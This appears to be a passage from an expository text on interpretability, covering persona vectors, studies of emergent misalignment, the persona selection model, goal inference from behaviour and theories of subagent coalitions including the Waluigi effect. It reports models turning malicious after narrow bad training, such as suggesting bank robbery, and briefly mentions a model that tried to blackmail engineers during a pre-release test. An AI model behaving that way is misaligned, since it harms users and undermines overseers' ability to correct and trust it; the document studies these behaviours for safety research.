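Researchers use the same kind of subtraction to find character traits in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. Researchers start with a description of a trait in ordinary words and collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't. They then average the model's activations over each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the activations, called a persona vector.

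Suppose that a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for flattering responses and (1, 5) for the others. The direction is (4, −3), and its length is 5. To monitor a new response with activations (4, 1), multiply matching entries, add them and divide by the length:

(4 × 4 − 3 × 1) / 5 = 2.6

The flattering group averages 2.8 on this scale and the other group −2.2, so the new response looks like flattery. Subtracting the direction to steer the model away from flattery gives (0, 4), which scores −2.4.

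Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 in work at Anthropic. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Chen's team found vectors for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and that adding a vector produced the corresponding behaviour. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training all moved the model along the same vectors. The vector for "evil" could be broken down into narrower features, including ones for insults and psychological manipulation.

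An average difference includes everything that differs between the two groups. If the flattering responses are also longer and more cheerful, the direction will partly measure length and cheerfulness. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that earlier work on activations found that character and style were entangled, and argues that researchers must compare any such direction with random ones.

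A language model's default character also corresponds to a direction in its activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds that a model's position along this direction reflects how closely it keeps to the role of a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues report that the same axis exists before a model is trained as an assistant, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. The model's position on the axis is "somewhat fragile", since both deliberate prompts and ordinary emotional conversations can move it.

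### Villains behind bad advice

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model trained further on the narrow task of writing insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each set. A grader scored the models' answers to 44 test questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misbehaviour, although a single score conveys far less than 6,000 written examples. Training on correct advice did not. The researchers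 infer that training can easily produce broad misbehaviour because the model already represents it.

To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder trained on the kind of text GPT-4o had first learned from:

1. They recorded the average activity of 2.1 million features on the test questions, before and after the bad training.
2. They took 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
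4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others were related to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their power to cause misalignment, so the more informative result is that subtracting them reduced misalignment in the retrained models, whichever field the bad advice came from. The toxic persona feature's activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

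The feature's activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning. But the models trained on 5% bad data never misbehaved in the tests, so the signal could equally be a false alarm for those models.

None of the retrained models showed the same mixture of misbehaviour as any single feature. Adding the toxic persona feature, for example, produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. It is therefore too simple to say that the model became a villain. The misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps with four examples of secure code in each, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned. Wang and colleagues add that they were looking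 for a behaviour they already knew about, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Adding a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found stories about villains and domination. The search shows what the features respond to, but showing that such stories created the features would require training a model without the stories.

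Both studies found their features by comparing a model before and after it became misaligned, so the features could be a by-product of that change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* addresses this by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, then testing whether they are enough to produce misaligned behaviour.

### Models as casts of characters

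Marks and colleagues at Anthropic generalise these findings. They argue that a language model first learns to predict text by simulating the people and characters who might have written it. Later training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person.

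The best evidence for this comes from changing the training prompts while keeping the answers the same. If the prompts explicitly request insecure code, the model learns to write the same code but doesn't become broadly misaligned. If training on bad outputs were enough to make a model misaligned, changing the prompts would make no difference.

Other results fit less well. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant a task that the Assistant likes, working out the odds for a pair of dice, and tails meant a task that it avoids. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants it consistently favoured the preferred task, whereas the version without assistant training was close to even. The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences affected text outside its own lines. Marks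 and colleagues set out three readings:

- The model itself has acquired goals and only plays the Assistant.
- The model predicts stories that turn out as the Assistant would like.
- The Assistant's traits have leaked into the model's other characters.

They say that the evidence so far doesn't decide between these readings.

Marks and colleagues also discuss mistakes that no sensible character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was true, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They compare this to a writer portraying a character badly. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because odd behaviour can be explained as a flaw in the portrayal while sensible behaviour counts as evidence of a character.

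*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that harmful training might shift the Assistant towards a bad character or damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. To see whether the Assistant can turn harmful without such damage, the paper proposes adding a second training goal that preserves how the model answers questionnaires in each character.

Marks and colleagues give an example in which two accounts fit the same answers. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to simulating Bob, who doesn't know.

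### Why behaviour doesn't determine goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe an agent as a pair. One half is a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The other is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Their argument runs as follows:

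1. We observe only behaviour, and both the reward and the planner are unknown.
2. Every reward function fits any behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and simply behaves as the agent does. More observation can't help, since this is true even if we know what the agent would do in every situation.
3. We therefore need a reason to prefer some pairs, and the obvious one is simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
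4. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour.
5. Some absurd pairs are barely longer than the behaviour, so they are among the simplest.
6. Any sensible pair has a mirror image of about the same length, which reverses both the reward and the planner.
7. The sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it must also specify where and how far the agent falls short of its goals.

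They conclude that simplicity selects an absurd pair. For the tit-for-tat player from the first section, these pairs all produce the same moves:

| Goal | Planner | Type of pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | plays tit-for-tat whatever the goal is | absurd |
| To make the moves that tit-for-tat makes | takes the action with the highest immediate value | absurd |
| To avoid the moves that tit-for-tat makes | takes the action with the lowest immediate value | absurd |
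| The highest total score | plans ahead, expecting retaliation | sensible |
| The lowest total score | plans ahead for the opposite of its goal | mirror image |

"Win at chess", together with a search program, is far shorter than a list of moves for every position. But the two together generate the behaviour, so the behaviour itself has an equally short description. An absurd pairing of goal and planner, such as "has no goal and plays whatever this program plays", can include the whole program and so be about as short.

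Steps 4 to 6 assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that makes any chosen pair very short. Step 7 is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that judgments about human irrationality contain a lot of detail that behaviour alone doesn't supply, since these judgments differ between cultures and even change when a person hears a new argument. For an agent with few biases, the sensible pair might be barely longer than the absurd ones, but its mirror image would still be just as simple.

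Whatever policy a helper follows, there is some goal consistent with the person's behaviour for which the helper falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible amount. People still infer one another's goals and often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions that people share about what others want and what counts as rational.

The persona selection model has the same two parts. The Assistant's intentions correspond to the reward, and the network's skill at portraying the Assistant corresponds to the planner. The "3 + 5 = 8" answer fits either a truthful character portrayed poorly or a character that wanted to give a wrong answer.

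### What internal evidence adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to consider whether looking inside an agent can reveal what it wants. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. The cards make this unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judged by the cards, or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and judged by his confidence. Her decision procedure would show which explanation is right, but only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that chance. If she wants the money, the procedure estimates the chance from the cards and calls if it is above half. If she wants to flatter Bob, the procedure estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below half.

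Researchers can check such labels by experimenting on networks. Mini and colleagues replaced and edited the cheese channels, and the network's moves changed roughly as they should if the channels hold the cheese's position. In the Olympics example, researchers could test whether the model's activations contain the 2024 results while it denies knowing them. If they do, the lying Alice becomes more likely, though the model might not be using that information.

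This narrows the choice of goals but doesn't settle it, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies if we treat each edit as another situation and the network's response as more behaviour. "Seeks cheese with a competent planner" and "avoids cheese with a reversed planner" predict the same response to every edit. Choosing between them requires an assumption about what a goal is.

One useful assumption is that a goal is a part of the network that can change while the rest keeps working. The maze network partly meets this standard, because after one edit it often still found its way through the walls to the new square. The absurd pairs don't identify such a part. Another natural assumption is that goals change more slowly than beliefs or moods, so a position on the Assistant axis that drifts during one emotional conversation is more like a mood than a goal.

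Even under these assumptions, the number of goals is unclear. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, the network ignored the cheese and headed for the corner, and the two changes did not interfere with each other. This suggests that separate parts of the network handle the cheese and the corner. But an agent with a single goal that gives some value to each would respond in the same way, so the result doesn't show whether the network is better described as one agent with mixed preferences or as two subagents competing for control.

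## A network modelled as a coalition of subagents

Deciding whether a network is one agent with mixed preferences or two competing subagents requires a definition of a subagent. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives such a definition and theorems about when several agents can merge into a single agent that suits them all. The theory covers most networks whose final step turns scores into probabilities, including language models.

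### Agents as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues define an agent as a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, such as the possible next tokens in a text. The agent's utility for an outcome (how much it values that outcome) is the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability under that distribution. If an agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to outcome A and 0.07 to outcome B, its utility is ln 0.90 = −0.105 for A and ln 0.07 = −2.66 for B, so it prefers A.

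They justify this choice in two ways. Training a language model already maximises the log-probability of the text it sees. And in active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent's goals are predictions that it acts to fulfil. In their example, preferring cats means assigning a high probability to seeing oneself pet a cat.

Neither justification is secure. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 90% doesn't necessarily want rain. Training also changes the model's probabilities to fit a fixed text, whereas the theory varies the outcomes while an agent's probabilities stay fixed. The definition also resembles one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs, the tit-for-tat player whose goal is to make the moves that tit-for-tat makes. It removes the uncertainty about what an agent wants by defining the goal directly from the behaviour.

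To combine agents, Lee and colleagues use logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

Here P₁(o) is the first agent's probability for outcome o, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The exponents β are the members' shares of influence, which also add up to 1. (Lee and colleagues call them weights, but they are not the network's weights.) The alternative is linear pooling, which simply averages the probabilities. With equal shares, two agents that agree on their favourite but not on their second choice combine as follows:

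| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Logarithmic pool | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.908 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.046 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.046 | 0.05 |

For outcome B, the logarithmic pool takes √(0.07 × 0.03) = 0.0458 and divides it by Z = 0.992.

Logarithmic pooling suits networks because their last step uses the same arithmetic. A language model computes a score for every token and makes each token's probability proportional to e^score. If a score is the sum of a and b, then e^(a + b) = e^a × e^b, so adding scores multiplies probabilities.

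Multiplying also gives each agent something close to a veto. If one agent gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.0001, the average is about 0.25, but the logarithmic pool gives √(0.5 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.007 before normalisation.

### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues use an agent's welfare gap to measure whether it benefits from joining a pool. The gap is the agent's expected utility when the pool determines the outcome, minus its expected utility when its own distribution does. A group is strictly unanimous if every member's gap is positive.

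In the example, Agent 1 on its own expects 0.90 × ln 0.90 + 0.07 × ln 0.07 + 0.03 × ln 0.03 = −0.386. Under the logarithmic pool it expects −0.381, a slight gain, and Agent 2 gains the same amount by symmetry. The pool takes 0.024 of probability away from B, Agent 1's second choice. About 0.008 goes to A, which Agent 1 values 2.55 more than B, and 0.016 goes to C, which it values 0.85 less than B. Agent 1 gains about 0.019 from the shift to A and loses about 0.014 from the shift to C.

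Under the average, by contrast, both agents expect −0.403, so both lose. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never produce a group in which some members gain and none lose. Their proof splits the gap into three parts:

welfare gap = agent's entropy − pool's entropy − KL divergence of the pool from the agent

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is, and KL divergence, as before, measures how far apart two distributions are. For either agent in the example:

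| | Logarithmic pool | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's entropy | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| Pool's entropy | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| KL divergence | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Welfare gap | +0.006 | −0.017 |

An average of different distributions always has a higher entropy than the members' average entropy, and the divergence lowers the gaps further. The average gap, weighted by each member's share, is therefore negative, so at least one member is worse off.

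This notion of benefit is narrow because, by the formula, an agent gains only if the pool is more certain than the agent by more than the divergence between them. An agent also prefers some other distributions to the one that defines it. For example, an agent with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) would do better if the outcome came from a sharper version of its distribution, such as (0.94, 0.06), and best if its favourite outcome always happened.

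This is why logarithmic pooling also fails when there are only two outcomes. If an agent gives the first outcome probability x₁ and the pool gives it x, the gap is

(x − x₁) × ln(x₁ / (1 − x₁))

An agent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the agent does. But the pool's probability for an outcome always lies between those of its members. With equal shares, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) pool to about (0.71, 0.29), so the first agent loses 0.125 and the second gains 0.045. If the two agents have different favourites, both lose.

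A third outcome makes unanimity possible because members can agree on a favourite and differ on the other two, as in the example. Lee and colleagues use this idea to build unanimous groups of any size. Each agent strongly favours a shared default outcome and has a private second choice, and pooling almost eliminates the second choices. But three outcomes don't guarantee unanimity. If one agent gives A a probability of 0.98 and another gives B 0.98, with each agent's remaining probability split evenly, pooling them with equal shares lowers each one's expected utility from −0.11 to about −2.4. Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of agents cannot form a unanimous group whatever their shares.

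Unanimity also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. If B and C in the first example counted as a single outcome, "not A", both agents would assign probabilities (0.90, 0.10), the pool would match them, and neither agent would gain. A language model's tokens are a convenient list of outcomes, but many differ only in spelling or spacing.

### One output, many coalitions

The main objection to the theory is that it allows far too many coalitions. Any way of writing a network's final scores as a sum of parts counts as one. Lee and colleagues themselves prove that any distribution P without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any number of different agents, with almost any shares. They choose all but one of the agents freely and then solve for the last. With two agents and equal shares, the last agent's probabilities are proportional to P² divided by the other agent's.

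The pool (0.908, 0.046, 0.046) from the first example therefore has many other origins:

| First member | Second member | Do both gain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.90, 0.03, 0.07) | yes |
| (0.864, 0.120, 0.016) | (0.864, 0.016, 0.120) | yes |
| (0.9974, 0.0026, 0.00003) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | no |

In the last row, one member almost always chooses A and the other chooses C 98% of the time. A network that outputs this pool could therefore be a coalition of two agents with similar preferences or of two that strongly favour different options. A further theorem shows that several members can be specified in advance and others still found to complete the pool. So someone convinced that a network contains a malicious subagent can always find a coalition that includes one.

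Requiring every member to gain excludes the fanatics but leaves infinitely many coalitions, because a small change to one member, with a matching change to the other, keeps both gaps positive. Lee and colleagues show that replacing a member with two subagents that pool to it leaves the whole unchanged, but one of the two can lose even if the original member gained. Whether every member gains therefore depends on how the network's output is divided, and the output doesn't determine which division to use.

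Lee and colleagues also try to exclude trivial coalitions of near-copies of the whole, writing that members which differ only slightly from the pool cannot all gain. The full theorem, in their appendix, makes an exception when each member's differences from the pool are uncorrelated with the pool's log-probabilities for the outcomes. The running example falls under this exception, because one member leans towards B, the other towards C, and the pool gives both the same probability. The members (0.907, 0.051, 0.042) and (0.907, 0.042, 0.051) are nearly identical to the pool, yet each gains about 0.0003.

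The theory does not locate the members in the network's weights. It uses only the output probabilities for a single token, so two networks that compute the same probabilities in different ways have the same coalitions. It also doesn't connect a member at one token to a member at the next, although a subagent with goals would presumably last for more than one token.

### The Waluigi result

Some users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite character. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Lee and colleagues propose a mechanism in which the model is a pool containing a helpful member, Luigi, and an opposed one, Waluigi. They prove that if Luigi's share rises while the model's behaviour barely changes, the rest of the pool must change to compensate.

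Suppose the model chooses between a helpful and a hostile answer. The members' preferences are log-odds, and the pool's log-odds are the members' log-odds averaged by share:

| Member | Log-odds of the helpful answer | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luigi | +2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Waluigi | −2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Before the change, the pool's log-odds are 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, a 60% chance of the helpful answer. Raising Luigi's share by 0.1 would add 0.2. To keep the total at 0.4, Waluigi's share must also rise by 0.1, and the neutral member's share must fall by 0.2. If training may raise the log-odds by 0.1, Waluigi's share needs to rise by only 0.05, and if it may raise them by 0.2, Waluigi's share need not rise.

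The general theorem extends the same calculation to any number of outcomes. It needs four assumptions: the members stay the same, only their shares change, the changes are small, and the model's overall behaviour moves much less than the increase in Luigi's share alone would move it. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which is an odd one for training meant to make a model more helpful. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. Such a penalty limits the total change, but it does not require Luigi's share to rise by more than the limit allows.

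Even with these assumptions, Waluigi's share need not rise, because another helpful member's share can fall instead. If the pool had a second helpful member with log-odds of +2, 0.1 of its share could move to Luigi with no other change. The inequality that Lee and colleagues prove includes a term for this. They then state a special case without the term, in which Waluigi is the only opposed member and no other member's share falls. But the shares must add up to 1, so if Luigi's share rises and no other member's falls, Waluigi's must fall. The special case can therefore never meet the condition under which they conclude that Waluigi must grow. The general inequality still holds, but it supports a weaker claim than "strengthening Luigi strengthens Waluigi".

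Their reason for expecting behaviour to stay close is also weak. They prove that if a model is a unanimous coalition, every sufficiently similar model is one too, and they assume that training keeps the model within this range. The proof keeps the shares fixed and adjusts each member slightly to match the new behaviour. So a small move towards helpfulness could make every member, including Waluigi, a little more helpful without changing any shares.

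Their proposed remedy, "Waluigi shattering", is to draw out the bad character deliberately and then suppress it. They prove that this reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. The argument is geometric. For small changes, the best possible reduction in the chance of a bad outcome is proportional to how much the available directions of change overlap with that outcome, and drawing out a new character adds a direction. If the existing members allow a reduction of 0.3 per unit of change, and the new direction contributes an independent 0.4, the best combination gives √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

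The comparison allows both strategies the same amount of change from the same starting model, so it leaves out the drawbacks and risk of making the model worse first. The result also requires that the existing members' directions not already cover the new one. Because the same output can be divided into any number of members, a large enough set will already cover every direction, and drawing out Waluigi will then add nothing. Whether the remedy helps depends on which members are real, which the theory does not specify.

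Lee and colleagues report no experiments on trained models. They cite earlier accounts of the Waluigi effect, and as motivation they mention that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail engineers during a pre-release test. Neither provides a way to measure a member's share. The nearest candidates for measurable members are the character directions that other researchers have found in language models. As a test, researchers could train a model on helpful answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point, and check whether the directions for hostile characters become stronger. Checking only for hostile answers would be insufficient, because the theorem concerns cases in which the overall behaviour hardly changes.

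### What the theory still rules out

Lee and colleagues' paper replies to part of the objection. They present the Waluigi analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have identified a mechanism in any particular model. In their account, the coalition's members need not be readable or correspond to a circuit, and "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are only convenient names for parts of the mathematics. They argue that if a model does contain such members, the theorems must hold for them.

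This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the theory assumes what a translation should establish. It also fits poorly with the paper's summary, which presents the Waluigi result as a formal account of something that happens in language models.

The objection applies less to the impossibility theorems, because they hold for every division into subagents. The members of a two-outcome pool can't all gain, whichever subagents they really are. But the theorems use Lee and colleagues' definition of welfare, so a real subagent whose goal differs from the logarithm of its own probabilities might gain where the theorems rule it out.

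One could also choose the members from the network's structure. Lee and colleagues note that networks with several attention heads can add up the heads' contributions to the scores, and a researcher could treat each head as a member. Each member would then have a known location, and ablation could test what it does. But this would equate subagents with parts of the architecture, and Bushnaq and colleagues found computations spread over several heads.

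### Units as players

An older and more literal approach treats every unit in the network as an agent playing a game, where each unit's strategy is its setting of its own weights. Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016), in *Deep Learning Games*, studied networks without loops whose activation functions are smooth and convex (never bending downwards). They proved that the Nash equilibria of the game correspond one-to-one with the critical points of training. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A critical point is roughly a setting of the weights at which the slope of the error is zero, so training by small steps stops there.

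In a simplified game, the players are two units in a row. The first multiplies the input by w₁, and the second multiplies the result by w₂. The input is 1, the desired output is 1, and each player chooses its weight to minimize the error, (w₁w₂ − 1)². Any pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is an equilibrium, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). So is (0, 0), where the network always outputs 0, because neither player can change the output alone. These equilibria are exactly the critical points of the error.

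Schuurmans and Zinkevich used this correspondence to train networks with regret matching, a method for learning to play games, and got competitive results with sparser networks (ones with fewer active connections). In the published NIPS reviews of *Deep Learning Games* (2016), one reviewer questioned whether the results apply to the networks people use. The concern is reasonable, since ReLU has a corner at zero and the logistic curve bends downwards for positive sums, so neither meets the stated condition.

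However widely it applies, this translation is not readable. A player's strategy is its list of weights, the same numbers that needed explaining. "The units are in equilibrium" is equally true of a network that plays Breakout and one that recognises digits, provided training has brought both to a critical point. The game describes how the weights settled during training, but it doesn't explain what the network does with an input.

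*Cortical prediction markets* (Balduzzi, 2014) gives the weights more meaning, though for simplified models of biological neurons. It treats each neuron as a rational agent that maximises a proper scoring rule, which rewards an agent for reporting its true beliefs. The logarithmic score that Lee and colleagues use is a standard example. In the model, the strength of each connection into a neuron encodes the utility the neuron expects after it and the neuron feeding it both fire. The paper compares the cortex to a prediction market, in which traders' bets combine into a forecast. A number labelled "expected utility" is easier to interpret than an unlabelled one, but a reader would still have to work out what thousands of such numbers do together.

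The units' goals are also as hard to determine as the goals of the members in Lee and colleagues' work. In *Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training*, Soltani Moakhar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2023) gave each unit control of its incoming weights and the selfish goal of making its outgoing weights as large as possible. Units in the next layer choose those outgoing weights, so a unit succeeds by being useful to them. Only the units in the last layer tried to reduce the error.

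Soltani Moakhar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the units' best strategy is close to backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight should change. Unlike in backpropagation, each unit rescales the signal it passes back. The two methods are the same when every scaling factor is 1, which the researchers admit may be unrealistic. On three standard image datasets, their networks did about as well as ordinary ones.

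The units in the two-unit game have the goal of reducing error, while most of these units have the goal of increasing their outgoing weights. Both goals can lead to much the same training, so it would be hard to tell from the weight changes alone which goal the units had, or whether they had one at all.
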